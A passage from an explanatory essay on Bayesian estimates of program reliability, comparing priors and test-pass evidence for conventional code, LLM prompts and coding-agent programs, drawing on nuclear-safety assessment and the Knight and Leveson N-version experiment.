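P(θ = 1 after three passes) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10 × 1/4) = 0.45/0.475, or about 95%.

Now suppose a tester puts 5% on each end and 90% in between. The same calculation gives 0.05/(0.05 + 0.90 × 1/4) = 0.05/0.275, or about 18%. The table compares the two testers' conclusions after three passes.

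| Prior on θ = 1, θ = 0 and in between | Perfect | θ > 0.95 | Next run succeeds | Next 1,000 all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 95% | 96% | 99% | 95% |
| 5%, 5%, 90% | 18% | 33% | 84% | 19% |

A tester who starts with a 45% prior probability that the program is perfect certifies a success rate of 95% with three tests. A tester who starts at 5% would need 341 straight passes to become 95% sure that the program is perfect.

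The difference comes from the prior odds, because three passes multiply the odds of a perfect program against an in-between one by four whatever the prior. Odds of 4.5 to 1 become 18 to 1, and odds of 1 to 18 become 4 to 18. The first pass eliminates the point mass at θ = 0, so it doesn't affect these odds. This matters for the claim by Zheng and colleagues that symbolic programs have an all-or-nothing prior. A large share of useless programs lowers the chance of a pass, but once a program has passed, trust in it depends on how common nearly perfect programs are compared with mediocre ones.

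A failure has a much larger effect than a pass. A perfect program never fails, so one failure reduces the point mass at θ = 1 to zero, and no number of later passes can make it positive again. If the fourth test fails, both testers are left with only the uniform part of their priors, so they have the same posterior, Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 0.67. The tester who had been 99% sure that the next run would pass is now 67% sure.

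*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) anticipates the objection that this is fragile and defends it as realistic. When a product with a reputation for being free of design faults fails, its owners normally take it out of service. They may find and repair the fault, which creates a new product with a new prior, or they may show that the failure had another cause or that the fault is too rare to matter. In each case they have to give up the old argument for trusting the product. The defence is convincing for a protection system whose owners investigate every failure. It is less convincing for someone checking phone numbers by eye, because marking one correct answer as wrong has the same effect as a real failure.

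### From failure-free tests to claims of perfection

Miller and colleagues were early to apply Bayesian priors to software that had passed all its tests. Their 1992 formulas don't require all inputs to be equally likely, and a tester can adjust the estimate when assumptions about the input distribution change. They thought the method particularly suitable for life-critical software and for reusable software, which receives new inputs in each new setting. With a Beta(α, β) prior on the success rate, the estimated failure probability after n passes is β/(α + β + n), which shrinks with every pass but never reaches zero.

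Littlewood and Wright suggest that engineers could sometimes set the two parameters from what they know about the system and how it was developed. Littlewood and Wright used the uniform prior instead for the reactor software. Engineers usually have plenty of evidence about development, such as inspections, proofs and the team's record, but it is hard to say what failure probability this evidence supports.

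Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, argue that such evidence bears more naturally on a different claim. In their experience, the people responsible for life-critical software don't think of an extra verification step as lowering a bound on the failure probability. They think of it as raising the chance that the software has no dangerous defects. The paper calls this the "perfectionist" position and contrasts it with the "statistical" one, which relies on realistic testing. One equation connects them:

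P(no failure in T runs) = P(perfect) + P(imperfect) × P(no failure in T runs, given imperfect).

The last term can't be negative, so the chance of getting through any number of runs without a failure is at least the probability of perfection. This lower bound becomes more valuable the longer the program is used. Bertolino and Strigini compare a reactor's protection system, which might face 60 demands in 30 years, with a critical system in a car model that makes three billion trips. A failure probability of 0.001 per demand gives the reactor system a 94% chance of never failing in those 30 years. For the cars, a failure probability of one in a billion per trip gives only a 5% chance of no failures. Nobody could test a car system long enough to support a much lower figure, but a 90% probability of perfection would guarantee at least a 90% chance that the system never fails in any of the cars.

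Systems with a backup gain a further advantage. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) describes a protection system with two channels, one complex and one very simple, where an accident requires both to fail on the same demand. Engineers can get a safe upper bound on the probability of this by multiplying the complex channel's failure probability by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. If those numbers are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, both channels fail on at most 1 demand in 20,000. This multiplication requires that, once both numbers are known, a failure of the complex channel gives no information about whether the simple one is perfect. Engineers can't just multiply the two channels' failure probabilities, because a demand that is difficult for one channel may be difficult for the other.

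Claims of perfection are plausible only for some software. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of a heavily checked program that compares a sensor reading with a threshold and outputs a single bit. Another is a program formally proved free of one kind of failure, such as deadlock, when the claim covers only that kind. They thought large telephone exchanges and popular word processors had a negligible chance of being free of defects. Even for good candidates, hardly anyone was collecting the statistics needed to estimate how often the methods succeed. They conclude that even moderate trust in perfection is very difficult to justify.

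A high probability that a program is perfect also doesn't limit how bad the program could be if it isn't. Bertolino and Strigini recall the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission. One realistic test would have exposed it. Testing is therefore still useful to someone who is 99% sure that a program is perfect, because a few tests can rule out the worst possibilities in the remaining 1%.

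### Using only the part of the prior that the assessor can defend

A tester who wants to combine a belief in perfection with test results still has to say how failure probabilities are distributed among imperfect programs. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can do this. People are good at judging probabilities when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert on critical software sees few products in a career and rarely finds out their true failure probabilities.

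Conservative Bayesian inference was developed for this situation. The assessor states only the parts of the prior that they can defend, and the method finds the complete prior consistent with those parts that gives the worst prediction after the tests. The assessor's full prior, whatever it is, would give a prediction at least as good.

The idea came from the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Bishop and colleagues recall that the software of its main protection system originally had to achieve a failure probability of 0.0001. The experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. At one stage they seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of 0.0001, they could treat 0.001 as certain. Bishop and colleagues asked when such a step is valid. Without any tests, an expert would need 99.91% confidence in 0.0001 before treating 0.001 as the failure probability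 on the next demand, because the small chance of being wrong might be a chance that the system always fails.

Passing tests can greatly reduce the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is no higher than 0.0005. The worst-case chance is about 0.0105 before testing and 0.00057 after 50 passes. It can never fall below 0.0005, because the worst prior puts the whole 99% at exactly that value. Bishop and colleagues removed this limit by adding a point mass at zero, which represents the belief that the program is perfect. If the expert's 99% includes a 10% belief in perfection, the worst-case chance after 1,000 passes is 0.00042. With a 90% belief, it is 0.00003.

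Strigini and Povyakalo reduced the expert's statement to a single number, the probability p that the program is perfect. The worst prior then puts p on θ = 1 and everything else on one lower success rate t. The proof uses a standard inequality to compare any distribution over imperfect programs with a single program that has the same chance of passing the tests already seen. Replacing the distribution with that program leaves the posterior probability of perfection unchanged but can only lower the chance of future successes. For example, a uniform distribution passes three tests with probability 1/4, and so does a single program with θ = 0.63. The probability of passing four tests is 0.20 for the uniform distribution but only 0.16 for the single program, because the uniform distribution includes programs with higher success rates, which are more likely to pass a fourth test after passing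 three.

After three passes, the chance that the next run succeeds is therefore

G = (p + (1 − p)t⁴) / (p + (1 − p)t³),

and the remaining task is to find the t that makes G smallest. If t is close to 0, three passes almost rule out the imperfect program, so G is high. If t is close to 1, the imperfect program hardly ever fails, and G is high again. The minimum is somewhere in between.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved a more general version, in which the assessor divides the range of failure probabilities into intervals and states a probability for each. Their Corollary 1 covers tests without failures. After k passes, the smallest chance that the next m runs all succeed satisfies

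G = tᵐ(m + k)/k.

For three passes and one future run, this is G = 4t/3. Putting it into the formula for G gives

(1 − p)t⁴ + 4pt = 3p.

With a 50% belief in perfection, this becomes t⁴ + 4t = 3, so t = 0.6925. The guarantee is 4/3 of that, or 0.92. In this worst case, the imperfect program fails on 31% of inputs but still passes three tests one time in three, often enough to remain a serious possibility after three passes. The next table gives the guarantees for other beliefs.

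| Belief in perfection | Worst θ for the next run | Next run succeeds, at least | Next 1,000 all succeed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| none | close to 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the assessor puts no probability on the program being perfect, the guarantee no longer holds, because the prior could be one in which every program has a success rate of 1%. Under that prior, the three passes were a one-in-a-million fluke, and the next run still has a 1% chance of passing.

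For a thousand runs, the guarantee is barely above the assessor's initial belief in perfection. Three tests can't distinguish a perfect program from one that fails once in a few hundred runs, which would probably fail at least once in a thousand. The method is more useful when the number of future runs is close to the number of past tests. After n passes, an assessor who started with a 50% belief in perfection has at least an 83% chance of seeing another n passes, whatever n is. Under the uniform prior, this chance approaches one half as n grows.

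The method also shows how much confidence a convenient prior can add. Suppose an assessor gives a program a 50% chance of being perfect and uses a uniform prior for its success rate if it is imperfect. After three passes, the next run succeeds with probability 0.96 and the next thousand all succeed with probability 0.80, compared with guarantees of 0.92 and 0.51. Confidence rises quickly under the uniform prior because it assumes that an imperfect program fails half the time on average, and a few passes rule out most programs that fail so often. Strigini and Povyakalo call the apparent caution of this assumption "deceptive".

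Salako and Muhammad find a similar gap for the reactor software. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 passes support a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46 demands. They then keep only that prior's probabilities for three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior with those probabilities requires 46,861 passes to support the same claim. Nine-tenths of those passes would therefore be needed only because the assessor doesn't know the prior's shape within each range. As the assessor specifies probabilities for more ranges, the guarantee approaches the answer from the full prior.

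A single failure reduces the guarantee to zero if the assessor has stated only a belief in perfection. The failure rules out perfection, and the stated belief doesn't exclude a program that almost always fails. The same happens if the assessor has divided the failure probabilities into only two intervals, however many successes accompany the failure. Salako and Muhammad defend this result against the complaint that it is too harsh. They reply that, to keep some guarantee, the assessor needs evidence that the program is very reliable even if it isn't perfect, and has to state that belief as well.

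### Priors that nobody holds

A prior with all its probability on two points is a strange belief, because it implies that a program is either perfect or has a success rate of exactly 0.6925, and that 0.69 and 0.70 are impossible. Zhao and colleagues object to such priors because a reasonable assessor may well think that a program has a 50% chance of being perfect, but would hardly ever put a 20% chance on one precise non-zero failure probability. Bishop and colleagues had already admitted that their worst-case priors could be too conservative to match an expert's real beliefs.

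Salako and Muhammad reply that the worst prior does not represent the assessor's beliefs "per se". The assessor's beliefs are the constraints, such as the 50% on perfection, and the worst prior is only a way to find the lowest prediction those constraints allow. This answers the charge of incoherence well. The guarantee of 0.92 holds for every prior with 50% on perfection, including any sensible one the assessor would write down given enough time, so the bound is true even if nobody believes the two-point prior.

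Even with this reply, the bound is true but of little help. Zhao and colleagues asked how much passing tests should increase the belief that a program is perfect. They considered an assessor who starts with a 50% belief in perfection and sees a 1% chance that the failure probability is above 0.001. In the worst case, the belief in perfection rises to 50.3% after 1,000 passes and about 50.5% after 100,000, and it can never exceed 50.5%. The worst prior gives nearly all the imperfect programs failure probabilities so close to zero that tests can't distinguish them from perfect ones.

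They "pruned" the set of priors before looking at any test results, removing those that no reasonable assessor would hold. They first ruled out point masses anywhere except at perfection and, as an illustration, described the imperfect programs with a Beta distribution. The worst cases were then U-shaped distributions, and the results hardly improved. When they ruled those out too, the belief in perfection rose to at least 56% after 1,000 passes, 78% after 10,000 and 96% after 100,000. They accepted that a regulator might refuse the restriction to Beta distributions, and they didn't know how much of the improvement would survive without it.

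Winkler and colleagues would object to the whole strategy because they want assessors to report their actual beliefs, not cautious substitutes. Their main complaint is that a cautious input can produce an incautious answer, as it did with the newborn's test. Conservative inference partly avoids this problem by searching for a new worst prior for each question. The prior that gives 0.92 for the next run implies a 75% posterior probability of perfection, but the worst case for perfection after three passes is still 50%. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore warn against quoting such by-products as conservative figures. The search also doesn't correct the assessor's initial 50% probability of perfection. If the assessor's grounds support only 5%, the correct guarantee for the next run is 0.65. All these calculations assume independent tests.

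Whether a U-shaped prior is reasonable depends partly on where a program comes from. Zhao and colleagues discarded such priors with safety-critical systems in mind, and a protection system that fails on almost every demand would be unlikely to reach an assessor. A script written five minutes ago may be wrong nearly every time because whoever wrote it misunderstood the task, or it may be entirely right because they understood it. Zheng and colleagues' all-or-nothing prior for symbolic programs has this U shape. We can check whether it is reasonable for ordinary code by counting how often real programs turn out to be useless, mediocre or perfect.

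## Measured priors for code and for prompts

Zheng and colleagues measured the performance prior for both code and prompts. They define it as the list of success rates obtained by repeatedly picking a task, picking a program that somebody has written for it, and measuring how often the program succeeds. Ideally the list would cover every task for which anyone has ever written a program, but they had only 70 tasks.

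### The experiment

The tasks come from four existing collections. Each structured regex task is an English description of a pattern that strings should match, as in the phone-number example. HumanEval is a set of short Python programming problems. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. List-function tasks do the same with lists of numbers.

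| Domain | Tasks | Form of the code | Model that ran the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured regex | 20 | Regular expression | GPT-4o-mini |
| HumanEval | 10 | Python script | GPT-4o-mini |
| ARC | 20 | Python script | Llama-3.1, fine-tuned |
| List functions | 20 | Lambda function | GPT-5-mini |

The paper is inconsistent about the model for ARC. A table in the appendix lists the fine-tuned Llama model, but the accompanying text gives GPT-5-mini for all tasks specified by examples, which include ARC.

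For each task, a language model wrote ten symbolic programs and ten prompts, 700 of each in total. The prompts had to produce the answers directly. For a HumanEval problem, the model running the prompt works out what the function should return for the given arguments, without writing the function. Zheng and colleagues ran every program and prompt on about 100 instances of its task, or 70,000 runs for each kind, and took the share of correct answers as its θ. They generated more instances for some tasks outside ARC that didn't come with enough.

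Most of the symbolic programs were either right on every instance or wrong on every instance. The prompts' success rates were much more spread out, and many prompts were nearly but not quite perfect. Both kinds of program faced the same tasks, so the difference can't be due to one kind having easier tasks.

A faulty program has θ = 0 only if it can't be right by luck. A regular expression that rejects every string is right on all the invalid ones, so its θ is 0.5 if half the test strings are invalid. The programs with θ = 0 therefore probably come mostly from tasks with many possible outputs, such as grids and lists. This matters for the phone-number example because a program with θ = 0.5 still passes three tests one time in eight.

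### Three passes applied to the sample

A tester can update a measured prior without fitting a Beta distribution to it. Each of the 700 programs starts with the same weight. After three passes, the tester multiplies each weight by that program's θ³ and rescales, so program i has posterior probability

P(i | three passes) = θᵢ³ / Σⱼ θⱼ³.

The next table applies this to two samples of 700. The counts are illustrative and follow only the general shapes that Zheng and colleagues describe.

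| θ | θ³ | Code before | Code after 3 passes | Prompts before | Prompts after 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 (43%) | 0% | 60 (9%) | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 50 (7%) | 2% | 190 (27%) | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 20 (3%) | 4% | 200 (29%) | 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.941 | 10 (1%) | 3% | 150 (21%) | 34% |
| 1 | 1 | 320 (46%) | 91% | 100 (14%) | 24% |

In this example, 380 symbolic programs are faulty, but 300 of them never give a right answer, so the first pass rules them out. Of the 600 faulty prompts, 350 are right at least 90% of the time, and three passes make these more probable than they were at the start. A prompt gains probability if its chance of passing three tests is above the prompt sample's average of 0.59, which is the case when θ is above 0.84.

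After three passes, the probability that θ exceeds 0.95 is 94% for the code and 59% for the prompt. Certifying the code at 95% takes four passes, while certifying the prompt takes 29. If the tester only needs a success rate of 80%, the prompt needs only four passes, so the difference almost disappears. The difference is large again over a longer run, where the chance that the next hundred answers are all correct is 92% for the code and 29% for the prompt.

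Zheng and colleagues' own posteriors after three passes look similar. For code, the probability is concentrated near θ = 1, while for prompts much of it remains on nearly perfect programs. A prompt with θ = 0.98 passes all three tests 94% of the time, so luck is the wrong explanation for its passes, although they describe such programs as "simply getting lucky".

### How the prediction error falls

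Zheng and colleagues also checked how well the posterior predicts a program's success rate as the number of tests grows. They drew a program from the sample, updated the model on some of the program's test results, and compared the posterior mean with the program's measured θ. The error fell with more tests for both code and prompts, and it was lower for code.

The illustrative samples show why. The table gives the absolute difference between the posterior mean and the true θ, averaged over all programs and all possible test results.

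| Tests seen | Code | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.04 |

Before any tests, θ is harder to predict for code than for prompts in this example. The best single guess for a program's θ is about 0.53, but almost no program is near that value. One test removes most of the error because it usually shows which end of the range the program is at. For prompts, the starting guess of 0.75 is closer to most of the true values, but a single result does little to separate θ = 0.9 from θ = 0.98.

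In this check, the programs being predicted come from the same sample that supplies the prior, so the prior is correct by construction. The result shows that prompts are harder to predict than code even for a tester who has the right prior, but not how well either prior would work on a new task.

Zheng and colleagues also measured accuracy by the posterior density at the true θ, and code did better on this too. This measure strongly favours code, because narrowing a spike in the density can make it arbitrarily high. The absolute error is easier to interpret.

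### What 100 instances can distinguish

A program that passes 100 out of 100 instances may not be perfect. The chance of passing all 100 is 90% with θ = 0.999, 37% with θ = 0.99, and still 13% with θ = 0.98. Under the uniform prior, 100 passes give a 95% lower bound of 0.97 on θ. So the spike in the measured prior for code contains programs with θ near 1, and an unknown share of them are imperfect.

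How much this matters depends on the claim. Suppose that all 320 "perfect" programs in the illustrative sample really have θ = 0.999. After three passes, the probability that θ exceeds 0.95 is still about 94%, but the chance that the next thousand runs all succeed falls from 91% to 34%. The experiment can therefore support the claim that three passes certify code at around 95%, but not that they show the code to be free of faults.

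The same limit affects the prompts, and finer measurements confirm that nearly perfect prompts exist. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) tested language models on all 9,801 products of two whole numbers from 1 to 99. The models ran with fixed settings that make their answers deterministic, so the success rate on this task is known exactly. The largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, got 98.6% right. It got about 137 products wrong, but a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about a quarter of the time.

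*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) measures a success rate even closer to 1. A fixed prompt asks GPT-4.1-mini for one move at a time in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. The researchers estimated the success rate per move from about 10,000 randomly chosen positions and used it to set a voting rule. Their system samples several answers for each move and accepts one when it is three votes ahead, the smallest lead that gives a 95% chance of completing the puzzle. By their formula, a required lead of three implies an error rate between about 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 270 per move. A prompt in that range would pass all of 100 test cases between 69% and 98% of the time, but without voting it would make hundreds or thousands of mistakes over the whole puzzle.

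Sampling error also spreads out the measured success rates. A prompt with θ = 0.9 might easily succeed on 87 or 93 of 100 instances. But the standard error of a program's success rate at that sample size is at most 0.05, which is too small to explain why one prior is all-or-nothing and the other is diffuse.

### Seventy tasks and three models

The 700 programs of each kind are less informative than 700 programs written for 700 different tasks. If a task description is ambiguous, the language model may misread it the same way ten times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show the effect of ignoring such clustering by simulating 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 0.025 for the average success rate, while the correct calculation gave 0.073. More attempts at the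 same 20 tasks don't solve the problem, because most of the uncertainty comes from having sampled only 20 tasks.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, each cluster is the ten programs written for one task. If half of the programs of some kind are perfect and all 700 programs are independent, the 95% margin of error on that share is about 4 percentage points. If the ten programs for a task always succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 70 observations and the margin is 12 points. The real margin is probably in between. Prompts for the same task can differ in how well they work. Sato found that a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters got every product right for numbers up to 26 with one wording and up to 43 with another.

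A margin of 12 points wouldn't erase the broad contrast between code and prompts. It matters more for rare programs that have a large effect on the posterior. In the illustrative sample, 30 symbolic programs have θ = 0.9 or 0.98, and these could all come from three tasks. If the experiment had happened to include three more such tasks, with 30 fewer perfect programs, the probability that the code is perfect after three passes would fall from 91% to 84%.

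Choosing tasks that both code and prompts can solve makes the comparison fair, but it also makes the sample unusual. The sample leaves out jobs that no short piece of code can do, such as judging whether a complaint is polite, even though many people use prompts for them. It also leaves out jobs that programmers would never give to a prompt. The two priors therefore describe programs for tasks that suit both, and a tester's typical prompt may not be one of these. Language models wrote all the programs, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that hiring people would have produced a more natural set. People may make different mistakes, such as forgetting one unusual case in code that is otherwise right.

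The prompt prior also pools results from three different models, which could make it wider than the prior for any one model. If one model got 80% on most of its tasks and another got nearly 100%, the combined prior would be wide, even though a tester who knew which model was running the prompts would have a narrow one. Each domain used only one model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the domain.

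Difficulty also matters. *REASONING GYM* (2025) is a library of over 100 types of automatically generated problems, including versions of ARC and list functions, with adjustable difficulty. In one task, the model reads out the numbers in a grid in spiral order. The grid has 2 to 10 rows in the easy version and 25 to 50 in the hard version. Most models were less accurate on most hard versions, sometimes much less. A correct Python function for the spiral task would normally work on either size, so its θ would stay the same.

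Dividing the work into smaller pieces can avoid the fall in success rate. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew, because each run of the prompt still had to find only one move. A prior for prompts depends on how much a single run has to do, so a tester shouldn't apply a prior measured on small inputs to much larger ones.

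### What stronger models do to the prompt prior

Zheng and colleagues report in an appendix that the prompt prior was diffuse with GPT-4o-mini but more like the prior for code with the stronger GPT-5-mini.

This comparison comes from a second set of experiments, on 60 more general prompt programs. Each prompt handles a whole domain, such as multiple-choice physics questions, Python problems or chores in a simulated household, and θ is the share of that domain's problems it gets right. The result therefore doesn't transfer directly to the 700 narrower prompts. Still, it suggests that the diffuse prior may describe a generation of models more than prompts in general. Zheng and colleagues' method for building a prior from similar programs also had less practical benefit with the stronger model.

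Other measurements show the same trend. On the easy versions of the *REASONING GYM* tasks, models trained for reasoning, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, had high accuracy on most tasks, while general-purpose models of the time did badly on many of them. In Sato's multiplication test, accuracy rose from 55.0% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 93.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 98.6% for both the 32-billion and 72-billion models.

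GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini are old models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer ones on 544 questions that people find easy, and average accuracy ranged from 68.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, to 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. So the choice of model makes a large difference to the prior even among recent models.

The questions come in groups of four close variants, so each group roughly shows how a model does on a very small task. For the twelve best models, most groups with any wrong answers had them on only one question, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. We would expect this pattern from nearly perfect programs. However, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the set is not a sample of ordinary work.

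Testing every case shows how rare a model's remaining errors can be. Sato found that GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied all 15,876 pairs of numbers up to 126, but answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. If that is its only mistake on numbers up to 127, a random sample of 100 products would miss it 99% of the time. The same model said that the string 11000 contains an odd number of ones. These tests asked for an immediate answer and didn't allow a calculator. Sato notes that a model that can call a calculator might never make this kind of arithmetic mistake, although it could still fail to call it when it should. With a calculator, the reliable part of the prompt program would be ordinary code.

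Better models therefore weaken the third premise of the argument, that prompts have a diffuse prior, but don't remove it. With stronger models, fewer prompts have intermediate success rates, but there is little evidence that the nearly perfect ones become perfect. A histogram based on 100 or 200 instances can't show whether they do, since a prompt with θ = 0.999 has an 82% chance of getting all 200 right. Some of the apparent movement towards the code prior could come from prompts that still make mistakes, but too rarely for the test to find them.

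Suppose, again only as an illustration, that 40% of a strong model's prompts are perfect, 40% have θ = 0.99, 10% have θ = 0.9, 5% have θ = 0.5 and 5% have θ = 0. After three passes, the probability that θ exceeds 0.8 is 99%, easily enough to certify the prompt at that level. The probability that θ exceeds 0.95 is 91%, a little short of certification. The next answer is correct with probability 98.4%, compared with 98.6% for the code in the first example. But the probability that the next hundred answers are all correct is 63% for this prompt and 92% for the code, and for the next thousand it is 46% and 91%.

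## How far a few passes certify deterministic code

In the illustrative samples, three passes were stronger evidence for code than for a prompt because few of the symbolic programs were nearly perfect but still faulty. Zheng and colleagues tested each program on 100 instances, which is too few to confirm that real code also has few such programs. That depends on how often faulty programs fail, which two experiments have measured with a million tests per program.

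### Why faults in code tend to show early

Code applies the same rules to every input, so if one rule is wrong, the program fails on every input whose answer depends on it. For example, if a programmer writes a regular expression for phone numbers and forgets that a number may start with a plus sign, the program rejects every international number. If a fifth of the strings in deployment are international numbers, three random tests expose the fault 49% of the time and ten tests expose it 89% of the time. If the expression instead requires nine digits when valid numbers have ten, the first or second test will probably expose the fault.

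Bertolino and Strigini separate the steps between a mistake and a wrong answer. The fault is the mistake in the code. An input that reaches the fault may put the program into an erroneous state, such as a wrong value in memory, and the program fails only if that value changes the output. For a faulty program,

P(failure) = P(error) × P(failure, given an error).

A fault may change few outputs, either because few inputs reach the faulty rule or because later steps discard the wrong value it produces. Early tests therefore reveal a fault only if it affects many inputs.

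*On the number and nature of faults found by random testing* describes 1,215 hours of random tests on 27 modules written in the programming language Eiffel. The first failure was likely to come within 30 seconds, but a computer can run many tests in that time, so this doesn't mean that three tests would have found a failure. Different runs of the test generator also found different faults.

### Testability and the probability of correctness

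Bertolino and Strigini define the testability of a program as the probability that a test rejects it, given that it is faulty. Testability depends on how the tester draws the inputs and on what the oracle checks. If the inputs come from deployment and the oracle checks only the outputs and judges them all correctly, testability equals the faulty program's failure probability.

Let h be the testability and p the prior probability that the program is correct on every input. A correct program passes n tests for certain, and a faulty one passes them with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. Bayes' rule then gives

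P(correct after n passes) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − h)ⁿ).

The table applies the formula to three passes when correct and faulty programs are equally likely beforehand.

| Share of inputs on which a faulty program fails (h) | Correct | Next answer wrong | Next 1,000 all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 89% | 5.6% | 89% |
| 31% | 75% | 7.7% | 75% |
| 10% | 58% | 4.2% | 58% |
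| 1% | 51% | 0.5% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% | 68% |

After three passes, the next answer is unlikely to be wrong at either end of the table. Three tests catch nearly all the programs that fail on 90% of inputs, and although they miss nearly all of those that fail on 0.1%, such a program will probably get the next input right anyway. The next run is most likely to fail when a fault affects about 31% of inputs, which is also the worst case under conservative Bayesian inference with a 50% belief that the program is perfect. A few passes can therefore make a high success rate credible while providing almost no evidence about whether the program is correct.

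Some earlier writers advised developers to make programs fail more readily when they contain faults, so that passing a test would be stronger evidence of correctness. Bertolino and Strigini point out that such a program is more dangerous if a fault escapes the tests. They recommend making faults easier to detect without making failures more common, for example by checking values inside the program during testing. The phone-number program could report the country code and the number of digits it found, along with its yes-or-no answer. A tester who checks all of these is less likely to accept an answer that is right by luck.

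The formula assumes a single value of h, but different mistakes can cause failures at different rates. Suppose that half of all programs are correct. Of the faulty ones, 80% fail on half of all inputs and 20% fail on one input in a thousand. With their average testability of 0.40, the formula gives a 99.4% chance that a program is correct after ten passes. Averaging (1 − h)ⁿ over the two kinds of faulty program gives the correct figure, 83%. Ten passes eliminate nearly all the programs that fail on half of inputs but almost none of those that fail on one in a thousand, and ninety more passes raise the probability only to 85%.

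Bertolino and Strigini note that debugging similarly lowers the average testability of the faults that may remain, because programmers tend to find the faults with the highest failure probabilities first. A program that fails its first test and passes after a repair can still contain faults, but they are likely to cause failures less often than the one the programmer fixed.

To use the formula on a real program, a tester needs a value for h. Researchers have tried to estimate it by planting faults in programs and counting how often tests find them. Bertolino and Strigini don't trust this method for complex software, because nobody knows whether the planted faults resemble real ones. They ask instead for measurements of how often real programs of a given class fail.

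### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Such measurements already existed for one small missile-defence program, which reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students at two universities to write the program in Pascal from the same specification. Each student received 15 inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. Each finished version then had to pass 200 random tests, with a fresh set for each student.

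Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. They wanted to know whether separately written programs fail independently, and found that they do not. For estimating θ, the useful result is how often each program failed.

Six of the students' programs never failed. Twenty-three were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst was right 99.03% of the time. The median program failed 97 times in a million. Twenty-one students had guessed how reliable their own programs were. Their median guess was 95%, and most guessed too low.

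A tester with a uniform prior would also have been too pessimistic. After 200 passes, the tester would expect a success rate of 99.5%, or about 4,950 failures per million, but the 27 programs averaged 702 per million. The tester would give a program an 18% chance of having a success rate above 99.9%, but 85% of the programs did.

The 200 tests can't explain this difference. They were good at rejecting poor programs, since one that fails on 5% of inputs has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing them all. But a program that fails once in a thousand runs passes all 200 tests 82% of the time, and even the worst of the 27 had a 14% chance. Most of the programs had success rates above 99.9% because of how the students had written and debugged them, which the uniform prior doesn't reflect.

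Some of the surviving faults look easy to catch. In one program, a call that should have passed the coordinates of three points used the wrong index for one of them. This caused only 1,297 failures in a million runs, which surprised Knight and Leveson. One likely reason is that many of the launch conditions require only that some group of points meet a criterion, so miscalculating one group often leaves the answer unchanged. Another programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, which caused 231 failures.

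These failure counts would have been lower if Knight and Leveson had checked only the launch decision. They counted a run as a failure if any of 241 results was wrong, and 240 of these were intermediate values. Bertolino and Strigini later recommended this kind of internal checking because it detects faults that the final answer would often hide.

How good these programs are depends on how long they have to run. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, call a program "effectively fault-free" if it is very unlikely to fail during its intended use, whether or not it contains a fault. They reanalysed the 27 programs and showed that the average failure rate underestimates the chance of a long run without failures. At the average rate of 702 per million, a program would have a 50% chance of passing the next thousand cases. Averaging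 that chance over the 27 measured rates gives 75%, because a few poor programs cause most of the failures. The uniform prior, after 200 passes, puts the same chance at 17%.

A thousand cases is still a short run for a defence system. Knight and Leveson estimate that if an unusual radar event occurs every ten minutes, a million cases correspond to about twenty years of operation. At that rate, the median program would fail about five times a year.

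### The same specification given to coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and run code. They combined five such systems with 23 language models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts at the missile-defence program. Of these, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on a million random cases.

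| Failures in a million cases | Students' programs, 1986 | Agents' programs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
| 1 to 9 | 2 (7%) | 0 |
| 10 to 99 | 6 (22%) | 2 (4%) |
| 100 to 999 | 9 (33%) | 18 (38%) |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 4 (15%) | 0 |
| 10,000 or more | 0 | 1 (2%) |
| Mean | 702 | 387 |

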